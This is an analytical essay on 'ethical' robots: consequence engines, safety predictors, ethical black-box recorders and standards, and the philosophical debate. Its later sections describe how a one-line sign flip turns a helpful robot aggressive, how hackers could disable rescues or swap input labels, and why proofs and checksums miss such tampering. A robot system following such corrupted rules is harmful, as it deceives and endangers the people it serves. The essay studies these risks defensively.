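A robot that considered everywhere a person could go, instead of predicting her path, would not try to rescue her. If she is 3 m from a hole and walks at 1.6 m/s, she could reach it within 1.9 seconds. A single robot standing in front of her would barely change that, because she can walk round it. In the worst case she falls whatever the robot does, so the 2014 rule would give it no reason to help.

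To avoid causing a collision, the robot needs one action that works whatever the person does. For a slow robot on a flat floor, that action is stopping, which is always available and depends only on the robot's own brakes. To prevent a fall, the robot has to change what the person does, and controlling its own wheels can't guarantee that.

If the robot overestimates how fast a person can move, it drives more slowly and is still safe, but if it overestimates how readily she will stop, it plans a rescue that fails. A guarantee against falls would need a limit on her behaviour that she cannot break, such as a gate across the path that the robot can close in time. The robot cannot offer that guarantee if it relies on her to step back.

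The methods can be combined. A consequence engine could choose the rescue using the most likely future, while a reachability check ensured that the robot had stopped before the person could touch it. The robot would then be guaranteed not to hit the person while moving, and would try to prevent the fall without a guarantee of success. This would suit the trials described earlier, where the proxy human turned aside or stopped without being hit.

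The check would sometimes forbid a rescue that could succeed only by bumping into someone. Under the 2014 scores, forbidding it would be the wrong choice, because a collision is less bad than a fall. It may still be the right choice for a heavy robot, because it is hard to predict how badly a collision will injure a particular person, and the predicted fall may not happen.

### Predictors that learn from data

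A robot can plan for a range of likely futures instead of a single one or every possible one. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues start with a program that has learned from recordings to predict pedestrians' paths. They measure its errors on separate recordings, then draw a region around each prediction large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A car that plans around these regions is guaranteed to avoid the pedestrians with that probability. They demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, at a junction full of pedestrians.

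The passing robot would then allow for the turns that people commonly make and ignore the very rare ones. It could drive faster than the reachability check permits, but with a small known risk. The guarantee holds only if the people the robot meets behave like those in the recordings, so data from a railway station might be of little use in a nursing home.

More recent systems learn the whole simulator. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy use a world model, a neural network trained to predict how a scene will change in response to the robot's actions. A second component learns to recognise when these predictions show a failure, and the system overrides any action that would make a failure unavoidable. In one experiment, it kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. Nobody had to write equations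 for how a bag spills, so this approach could greatly help with dangers that are hard to program by hand. But the safety calculation depends on the accuracy of the learned model, so it lacks the firm guarantee that comes from known limits on speed and braking.

Both systems predict harm that the machine itself would cause, the car by hitting a pedestrian and the arm by tipping a bag. A robot that rescues people needs to predict both what would happen to someone if it stayed away and what she would do if it stepped in. Recordings of pedestrians can help with the first prediction but are much less useful for the second, because hardly any of those pedestrians had a robot move into their path to stop them. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car does not change how the pedestrians move, but a rescue works only if the robot changes how the person moves.

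Researchers could collect the missing data without putting anyone near a hole. They could have a slow, soft robot step in front of volunteers on a level floor and record how many stop, walk round it or carry on towards their destination. Those figures could replace the assumption that everyone stops at half a metre.

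## What the transparency claims amount to

If a robot keeps a record of its predictions and decisions, people can examine them after something has gone wrong. Bremner and colleagues built such a recorder into the 2019 robot. They claim that a robot that applies explicit rules to simulated outcomes can show why it acted, and they call this property transparency. The word can mean three different things:

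- **Readable rules:** someone can look at the program and work out what the robot would do in a given case.
- **Reconstructable decisions:** an investigator can establish how the robot arrived at a particular action in the past.
- **A robot that its user understands:** the person living or working with it knows roughly what it will do next and why.

A robot can have one of these properties without the others. An engineer may know every rule in a program but not which one applied on a particular occasion. Many people can predict what their robot vacuum cleaner will do without having seen its code.

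The 2019 robot's rules are readable because each is a short list of comparisons in a fixed order, but people may still misread them. The published definition has one set of inequalities reversed, which a reader is unlikely to notice without trying an example. The team's main evidence for transparency is about reconstructing past decisions, which required a recorder.

### A flight recorder for robots

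Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, proposed the recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). Their ethical black box continuously stores a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators can find out how and why the robot caused an accident. They argue that robots are unlikely to win public trust without such a recorder.

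Their model was the aircraft flight recorder, which larger aircraft began to carry in 1958. Early versions stored navigation data and the pilots' control movements, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From* says that flight and cockpit voice recorders have probably done more for aviation safety than any other invention.

A flight recorder captures what the pilots did, but investigators have to infer why from the voice recording and other evidence. A robot's reasoning is a program, so a recorder can store its steps. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) therefore recommends recording the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, which would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

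### Reconstructing a rescue

The 2019 robot logged the tracking data, the candidate actions and the scores for each simulated outcome. It also logged its beliefs in every cycle, the rule it ran, the results of any comparison between actions, and the plan it sent to the robot's controller. Every item had a time stamp. Bremner and colleagues took their account of each experiment directly from these logs. For the third experiment, in which the robot had no orders and the proxy human walked towards the dangerous object A, the first decision can be reconstructed like this:

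1. *Positions.* The proxy human's direction of travel points to A.
2. *Candidate actions and scores.* The controller proposes going to A or to the safe object B. In both simulations, the proxy human ends up less than 1.5 m from A, which is below the threshold.
3. *Belief and rule.* The robot adds the belief that it needs new plans and runs the planner rule.
4. *New candidates.* Of the planner's three interception points, only the first two keep the proxy human far enough from A.
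5. *Comparisons.* Those two points tie on the human's safety. There is no belief about an order, so the robot skips obedience. The first point keeps the robot itself further from A.
6. *Output.* The robot selects the first interception point.

The log is trustworthy in one important respect, because the beliefs in it are the data that the rules actually used, rather than an explanation generated afterwards by another program.

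The log also lets investigators test what would have changed the robot's decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends why-because analysis, in which investigators test a supposed cause by checking whether the outcome would have happened without it. The answer is often guesswork when a person made the decision, but with the robot an investigator can change one logged distance, apply the rules again and see whether it would have chosen differently.

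To do this, the investigator also needs the thresholds, which are not on the team's list of logged items. The same distances can lead to different choices under different thresholds, so a recorder should store the thresholds and the program version along with the decisions.

### What an investigator could learn from a single score

Bremner and colleagues say that decisions were much less transparent in the 2017 design, which gave each action a single score. The size of the difference depends on what the robot records.

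Suppose the robot had stored only the final scores, and an investigator found that it had chosen an action scoring 0.25. Under the 2017 formula, the investigator could not tell whether the person and the robot were both completely safe but the robot had disobeyed an order, or whether the person was 14 cm from the danger.

If the robot had also stored the two safety values and whether it obeyed, the ambiguity would disappear. The investigator could redo the arithmetic and test changes to it, just as with the rules. Explicit rules therefore have a fairly small advantage for reconstructing a decision, provided both robots log their inputs.

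The advantage is larger when someone asks why the robot chose an action. The 2019 log records which consideration decided the choice. In the rescue, the options tied on the human's safety, so the robot's own safety was the deciding one. The 2017 score adds together obedience and the robot's safety, so an engineer would have to work out how much each contributed and then put that into words.

Neither design would explain a neural network's prediction. If engineers replaced the NAO's simple simulator with a learned one, the log would still show which outcome the robot expected and how the rules used it, but it would not give a readable reason for expecting that outcome.

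### Whether the prediction was sound

The log records that the robot predicted danger, but it doesn't establish that the person was in danger. In the third experiment we know the prediction was right, because the team had programmed the proxy human to go to A. Once a real person has stopped in front of the robot, nobody can see where she would have gone, which would be the best evidence that she needed rescuing. The log looks the same whether she was heading for a hot pan or for the cupboard beside it.

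Errors in the robot's measurements can be just as hard to spot. In the 2018 corridor experiment, the tracking system's coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees. A log of such a run would contain the rotated positions and the predictions based on them. These would all be consistent with each other, so an investigator would need an independent source, such as a separate camera, to discover the mistake.

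The log also cannot show whether the threshold was right. If someone burns her hand after the robot has judged her far enough from the stove, the log can show that the robot applied its 1 m limit correctly, but whether that limit was sensible depends on how people get hurt and how much interference they will accept.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* therefore overstates what the recorder can do when it says the recorder would reveal "exactly why" a robot made a mistake. The recorder can show which data and rules produced the decision, which greatly narrows the search, but if the data were wrong, the investigator still has to find out why.

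Robot makers could learn some things from a large collection of logs that they cannot learn from one. Airlines no longer keep flight data just for crashes. *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From* explains that recorders have worked so well that the industry has had to rethink what counts as an incident and what the data are for. Robot makers could likewise look at all the occasions when a robot predicted danger but was too far away to intervene. If only 300 of 1,000 people then went where the robot predicted, its predictions would be too inaccurate to justify blocking anyone's path.

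### What the draft standard requires

The black box later became part of RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robots. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had built and tested several model recorders, including ones for the e-puck and MIRO robots. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) then published a first draft of a standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* and invited comments.

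The draft defines three kinds of record. The first identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details. The second gives the number of stored records and the dates they cover. The third holds operational data, such as motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, commands and decisions. When storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

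The draft would preserve much less of the robot's reasoning than the 2019 log did. It would record each decision as a four-digit code with an optional reason. In the example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". The draft has no dedicated fields for the actions the robot rejected or the outcomes it predicted. A maker could put them in fields reserved for its own use, but an investigator would then need the maker's key to read them. The maker also chooses the decision codes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* imagines a common "Ethics Markup Language" for writing down a robot's ethics, which might help with this.

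Every field in an operational record is optional except the times, the record's size and a checksum, so a recorder that stored almost nothing about the robot's behaviour could arguably comply. The suggested interval between records of motor and short-range sensor data is also long, at 2 seconds. The e-puck's rescue in 2014 took 1.6 seconds from prediction to interception, so it could have happened entirely between two records.

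These gaps are reasonable in a first draft meant to suit many kinds of robot. But for a robot with a consequence engine, the standard should require the recorder to log the candidate actions, their predicted outcomes and the thresholds every time the robot makes a decision.

### Levels of transparency, and what users understand

A record that satisfies an investigator may be useless to the person the robot has just stopped. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, therefore rates transparency separately for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers in legal cases. The ratings for each group run from level 0, which means no transparency, to level 5. Winfield led the standard's development, according to UWE Bristol's *Responsible robots*.

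For users, the lower levels involve documentation and training. At level 3, the user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. A consequence engine seems well suited to level 4 because it already simulates actions it has not taken. The 2019 experiments did not test any of this, since the only "user" was another robot.

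Winfield and van Maris's group suggest that a robot could use its black box to answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that the robot would then have to read from the black box, which breaks the rule that data flow only from the robot to the box. Keeping a second copy of the recent log for explanations would solve the problem.

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson found that people who saw a live display of a robot's decision-making understood its behaviour better than people who saw only the robot. This is some evidence for explaining a robot's decisions during use, but the display was not an accident log, and understanding a robot's decisions does not make them correct.

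Explanations would be especially useful for correcting predictions, because the user knows where she was going and an investigator cannot find that in the log. If the robot tells a cook that it blocked her because she was about to touch a hot pan, she can reply that she was heading for the cupboard. An explanation that gave only the rule, such as "I must protect people", would not reveal the mistake.

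### Staged accidents

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues worked through an invented accident to show how an investigation might use a black box. Rose, an elderly woman with a home-support robot, climbs on a chair, falls and lies on the floor until a neighbour finds her. The robot should have called for help but did not.

The black box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, which relayed data from the fall sensors. It also contains faulty sensor readings and no record of the fall. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. A cleaner tells the investigators about wiping the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably caused the faulty readings. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm, and they recommend a backup connection and alerts that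 go to an engineer.

The example shows how a log and witnesses can complement each other. The researchers invented both the accident and the data, so the example is not evidence that the method works.

They also planned three staged accidents with real robots, in which volunteers would play the people harmed, the witnesses and the investigators. RoboTIPS has since run one, in which a robot's misbehaviour had supposedly caused a girl psychological harm. For ethical and practical reasons, the team acted out only the investigation. The investigators found the cause by combining witness statements with the black box data. The project also took the case as a warning about the risks of people, especially children, treating robots as human.

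This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the recorder contributed, because the investigators also had witnesses. In a better test, several teams would investigate the same accident, and only some would see the log. The log's contents could also vary between teams. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues had proposed experiments in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* on what a recorder needs to store to help investigators. For robots like the NAO, the most useful comparison would be between a log of only sensor data and movements and one that also included the simulated outcomes.

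### Privacy, cost and control of the data

A black box in a home could become a surveillance device. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues expect that one for the humanoid robot Pepper would store camera images, sound and the robot's position. Even without images or sound, a record of where a person was all day can reveal when they sleep and who visits.

One reply is that the recorder overwrites old data and that the draft standard makes images and sound optional. The ethical decisions of the 2019 robot can be reconstructed from positions and distances alone. But if data is deleted quickly, it may be gone before anyone needs it. A car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, while an aircraft's typically keeps 17 to 25 hours. A car can save its data when it detects a crash, but Rose's robot never registered her fall, so a 30-second recording would have been overwritten long before the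 neighbour arrived. A home robot probably needs to keep about a day of data, with strict limits on who can open it. An Oxford Robotics Institute project on driverless vehicles examines these ethical risks and whether the public accepts such recorders.

Cost is a weaker objection. In the draft standard's example, the recorder stores an image of 307,200 bytes every 10 seconds. That comes to about 2.7 GB a day, or 5.3 GB in the text format the draft prescribes, so a 128 GB memory card would hold more than three weeks of images. Records of reasoning take far less space. The whole data archive Bremner deposited from the 2019 study is only 720 kB. Investigations would cost much more than storage, because they need trained people and time.

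The most serious objection is that the maker may control the evidence. After Rose's accident, her family would have depended on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn anything. Bremner and colleagues note that car companies have so far let only their own experts see the data from partly autonomous vehicles, and argue that the benefit of outside scrutiny outweighs fears about liability.

Companies are unlikely to find that argument persuasive on its own. Aviation deals with the problem by allowing information from a major accident investigation to be used only to improve safety, not to assign blame. This makes people more willing to be open, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The case for an ethical black box* that the recorder is essential for accountability. Someone injured by a robot may want compensation as well as a safer model, so the rules would have to settle in advance whether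 that person could use the log in court.

Outside access is also of little use if the maker can alter the records first. The draft standard protects each record with a checksum that need not be cryptographic. The checksum can catch accidental damage, but anyone who changes a record can calculate a new one to match. A digital signature would help if someone other than the maker held the key. Regularly sending cryptographic hashes of the log to an independent body would also help.

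A voluntary standard cannot force a maker to do any of this. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, set out a roadmap that links standards to regulation and public engagement. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, imposes a limited duty of this kind. Machines with some autonomy whose behaviour evolves by itself must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. National authorities can use the data to check that the machine meets the rules, but the duty gives an injured person no right to see it. The duty would probably not apply to the 2019 robot, because that robot's rules do not change.

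## Whether such a robot is ethical, and how easily it can be turned against people

The Bristol researchers called their 2014 robot "minimally ethical", meaning that it predicts what its actions would do to someone else and chooses among them by a fixed rule about harm. They did not claim that it understands the rule or could have adopted another. In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield calls such a machine an "ethical zombie" because it behaves ethically only as its programmers specified.

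The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the team's paper and accepted, in a limited form, the claim that the robot is ethical, according to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). Any plausible moral theory, she wrote, gives some weight to consequences, so the robot takes into account one kind of moral consideration. That does not mean it can choose the right action all things considered. Her defence is sensible but narrow, since the robot takes into account only physical danger, not consent, promises or a person's wish to be left alone.

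### Where the robots fall in Moor's scheme

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four categories, which Winfield illustrates mostly with cutlery:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | any machine whose use can have good or bad effects | a kitchen knife |
| Implicit ethical agent | a machine designed to avoid bad effects | a blunt plastic knife on an aircraft, or a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it |
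| Explicit ethical agent | a machine that reasons about ethics | a few laboratory prototypes, in Winfield's view |
| Full ethical agent | an agent that makes moral judgements and can justify them | an adult human of sound mind |

Winfield counts the 2014 robot as an explicit ethical agent because it simulates the consequences of its actions and applies ethical rules to them. He says it is not a full ethical agent, since it cannot choose its rules or justify its decisions afterwards.

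Sharkey disagrees and thinks the robot may be closer to a cash machine, Moor's example of an implicit agent, which does the right thing because someone programmed it to hand over the right amount. Moor expected an explicit agent to handle a variety of situations and give persuasive reasons for its decisions, and the 2014 robot could do neither.

Sharkey's argument is more convincing about that robot, whose ethics consisted of a penalty for bad outcomes and a pull towards anyone in danger, both added to the pull of its goal. The case for calling the 2019 robot an explicit agent is stronger, because it compares human safety, obedience and its own safety separately, and its log records which of them settled a choice. But it too handles only one kind of situation, and although it can report that it ranks obedience above its own survival, only its designers could defend that ranking.

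### Ethics or safety

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) raise a broader objection in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine that does its own moral reasoning without a person's input at the time. One reason researchers give for building such machines is that they would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already prevent harm by adding safety features, such as guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, or by limiting where people use a machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, and that calling a machine moral invites users to believe that it cares about them. They cite Sharkey as another critic who wants roboticists to build safe machines and stop describing them as ethical.

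*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight authors, including Winfield. He returns to his example of a passer-by who stops someone, here a child, from walking into a hole. He argues that the act keeps her safe but is also moral, because the passer-by intended to protect her. He adds that robots have no intentions of their own but carry out the good intentions of their designers.

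Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of the critics' case. If the designer's intention makes the robot ethical, then a lawnmower guard is ethical in the same sense, because somebody fitted it to protect people's feet.

Susan and Michael Anderson make the stronger reply that ethics means doing the best action available, which may involve some harm, such as when a robot pushes a child over to keep him from running in front of a car. The Bristol robot made the same kind of choice when it accepted a collision to prevent a fall. A mower guard only stops the mower from injuring someone, whereas the robot compares one harm to a person with another and sometimes causes the smaller one. Its designers fixed the ranking of harms in advance, but the robot applies it to layouts they never listed.

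Another contributor, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, uses a different case to distinguish safety from ethics. A patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, and a care robot keeps feeding her without injuring her. The robot is safe, but many people would think it was doing wrong. The example works against the critics, but it also shows how limited the Bristol robots are, because a robot that ranks outcomes only by physical danger would have no reason to stop feeding her.

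Adam Poulsen would let robots make ethical decisions only if those decisions cannot override safety features. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control when she is about to hit something. This ordering suits a wheelchair, but on the Bristol robot, a safety feature that forbade all contact with people would prevent the robot from deliberately colliding with someone to save them from the hole.

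"Safe" therefore describes most of what the Bristol robots do, and "ethical" adds meaning only when the robot has to weigh one harm against another. The critics are also right that there is often a simpler remedy, since a fence around a hole that stays in one place will protect more people than a robot.

### One robot, three scoring rules

Whether or not the robot is called ethical, a very small change to its program can reverse its behaviour, as Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*.

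"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" starts from a swindler's shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. The player's robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and can point out the right cup, but it could also use what it sees to win the game for itself or to make the player lose.

Vanderelst and Winfield built a version of the game with two NAO humanoids, one standing in for the person and the other acting as the assistant. Two spots on the arena floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The correct button brought a notional reward and the other a penalty. The team gave only the assistant the correct answer, so the proxy human's choice was in effect random.

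The assistant used a version of the ethical layer from the earlier humanoid experiments. It predicted which button the proxy human was walking to and simulated five candidate actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. It assumed that the proxy human would go wherever the assistant pointed.

For each action, the layer calculated a value for the proxy human and one for the assistant, using the same S-shaped curve as before but with distance measured from the incorrect button. An agent on that button scores 0.08, and one at least a metre away scores almost 1. Writing q(human) and q(robot) for the two values, the three versions of the assistant differ only in which quantity the layer maximises:

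| Version | Quantity maximised | Proxy human heads for the correct button | Proxy human heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q(human) | assistant does nothing, and the proxy human reaches it | assistant points to the correct button, and the proxy human switches to it |
| Competitive | q(robot) | assistant gets there first and blocks the way | assistant goes to the correct button and leaves the proxy human to its mistake |
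| Aggressive | −q(human) | assistant points to the incorrect button, and the proxy human switches to it | assistant does nothing, and the proxy human reaches it |

Reversing the sign of the values is enough to make the ethical assistant aggressive. Suppose the proxy human is on its way to the correct button. Doing nothing has a value of almost 1 and pointing to the incorrect button has a value of 0.08, so the ethical assistant prefers to do nothing. With the sign reversed, the values become almost −1 and −0.08, so the aggressive assistant prefers to point to the incorrect button.

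Vanderelst and Winfield plot three runs for each of the six cases, 18 in all. The assistant behaved as the table describes, a result they call "hardly surprising". So few runs are little evidence of reliability, but they are enough to show that the change works on a physical robot.

The scoring formula does not fully explain the behaviour, though. When the proxy human is already heading for the incorrect button, the aggressive assistant scores −0.08 whether it does nothing or points to that button, so something outside the published formula must have broken the tie.

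The competitive assistant's reason for moving is also weak. The formula gives higher scores for distance from the incorrect button and does not depend on whether anyone has pressed the correct one. If the buttons were 2 m apart and the assistant started 1.5 m from each, staying put and walking to the correct button would both score almost 1, differing by about four millionths. The layer would still make the assistant walk, because it imposes the highest-scoring action whenever the gap between the highest and lowest scores is large enough. A designer who wanted a robot to compete for rewards would need a better formula.

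The aggressive assistant also depends on a proxy human that always obeys. A person who noticed the pattern could win every game by ignoring the assistant when it pointed and changing course when it did not. A manufacturer who wanted to keep cheating people could therefore mislead them only occasionally.

### From helping to harming

The experiment supports an argument that runs roughly as follows:

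1. To help someone, a robot must predict what its actions will do to her and know which outcomes are good for her.
2. The same predictions can be used to harm her.
3. Switching from one use to the other takes only a small change to the program.
4. So building robots that help people makes it easy to build robots that harm them.

How much a robot needs to know about a person depends on how it helps. It can brake to avoid hitting her without knowing what she wants, but to keep her out of a hole it needs to predict where she is walking and treat a fall as bad. Vanderelst and Winfield expect future ethical robots to need a basic understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences, desires and emotions, which would give a dishonest designer much more to exploit. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to a companion robot that advises its owner than to one that keeps people out of holes.

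A robot that can predict harm also needs a harmful action to choose before it can do harm. The shell-game assistant had one, since it could point to the incorrect button. If someone reversed the 2014 rule in the four-action example, the robot would let the person fall, but none of the four actions would push her in. Similarly, reversing the 2019 robot's comparison of human danger would stop it from rescuing people, but it could not lead someone from a safe path to the dangerous object. Its controller proposes only going to one of two objects, and its planner adds only interceptions. An attacker would have to add new actions to make the robot lead people into danger.

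In the shell game, the change affected only one line. That matters most for accidents, because a typing error can produce a minus sign. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because someone who can edit one line of a robot's program can usually edit a hundred, and a manufacturer can write whatever it likes. The ethical robot does save someone who wants to misuse it the much harder work of building the tracking and the simulator.

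### Whether a robot without the layer is safer

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot. But they argue that an ethical robot is far easier to turn into a weapon than an ordinary one, because its behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can reverse. In his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Winfield calls these few lines of code a single point of vulnerability.

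The comparison is doubtful for driverless cars, the example that worries them most. A car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them, and its planning software already penalises routes that come too close. An attacker could reverse that penalty even in a car with no ethical layer. The car's weight and speed make it dangerous with or without the layer. The layer adds more risk to a machine that would otherwise have no model of people, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that someone has adapted to give advice.

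Leaving the layer out also deprives people of its help. In the shell game, a player who guesses wins half the time. She always wins with the ethical assistant and never wins with the competitive or aggressive one. If the assistant is corrupted with probability *c*, she wins with probability 1 − *c*, so she is better off with it as long as *c* is below one half.

The limit is stricter when a corrupted robot can do more harm than a good one prevents. If the benefit is *b* and the harm is *h*, the layer is worth having only if *c* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, *c* must be below about 0.1%. An attack on a whole fleet could come close to that ratio, because every robot would fail at once. But *h* should include only the harm that the layer makes possible, and Vanderelst and Winfield do not estimate it.

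### The proposed safeguards and the change of mind

Vanderelst and Winfield distinguish three risks. One is that a dishonest manufacturer might build in subtle behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. They see no technical remedy, but expect standards and the fear of exposure to discourage it. Another risk is that users or support engineers might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. The remedy is to make the robot's ethics impossible to adjust, but then a user could not correct a bad setting, such as one that makes the robot block her whenever she approaches her own stove.

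Vanderelst and Winfield consider malicious hacking the most serious risk. They suggest encrypting the ethical rules, or having the robot check them with a secure server before using them. In their 2016 preprint, a failed check would disable the whole robot. In the 2018 paper, it disables only the ethical functions, and the robot keeps working without them. The later version is better for a robot whose other work matters, but an attacker could then stop the rescues just by cutting the connection to the server. A digital signature that the robot checks for itself would avoid this. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that technical measures would deter the most determined hackers, who might steal the keys, and they also call for regulation and legislation.

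The preprint and the published paper report the same experiments but reach different conclusions. In 2016 the two researchers advocated ethical robots, as long as laws prevented their misuse. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. Winfield confirms the change in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), writing that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In 2013 he was even more confident, and the danger he discussed was that people might feel obliged to grant such robots rights.

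The change rests on a different judgement of how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, since no new experiment prompted it. That judgement is reasonable for a robot that controls something dangerous and offers only a small ethical benefit. It doesn't hold for every safety-critical robot, because the added risk depends on what the robot can already do.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replied in 2019 that this was premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. In his 2025 talk, he said there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably would not be for some years. Such a moratorium would also be easy to evade, because a company could sell the same program as a safety feature. Adding the minus sign would turn that robot against people just as easily.

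### What a proof could detect

A model checker could find the minus sign if the property it checks refers to the person. For example, the property could require that if the robot predicts that she will press the incorrect button, no other action would have prevented it. The aggressive version violates this whenever it sends her to the incorrect button, and the checker would return such a case as a counterexample. Checking only that the layer imposes the highest-scoring action whenever it intervenes would not reveal the minus sign, because the ethical, competitive and aggressive versions all do this and differ only in how they calculate the score.

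To catch a change to the code, the checker must also examine the line that was changed. The 2019 proof would have caught a change in the order of the laws, but it would have missed a reversed distance comparison because it left out the code that compares distances.

Someone could corrupt the engine that Dennis rebuilt in 2015 in a similar way, by editing its list of priorities. If robots came before humans on the list, the robot in the four-action example would turn left or stand still, and the person would fall. A proof that the engine follows its list would still succeed after the edit, but the property about human falls that Dennis and colleagues proved would no longer hold.

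Even the right proof covers only the program that was checked, so it no longer applies if a hacker changes the program afterwards. To prevent this, an independent body could sign the verified program, and the robot could be built to run only that version. Writing the ethics in a few lines of code leaves less to check after each update, and the 2019 check for two actions was fast enough to repeat every time.

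None of this would protect the robot from false information. In the shell game, the team told the assistant which button was correct. If an attacker swapped the two labels, the unaltered ethical assistant would behave exactly like the aggressive version, pointing the proxy human to the incorrect button whenever it was heading for the correct one and otherwise doing nothing. The code would still match its signature and every proof about it would still hold, so only checking the labels against the real buttons would reveal the attack.
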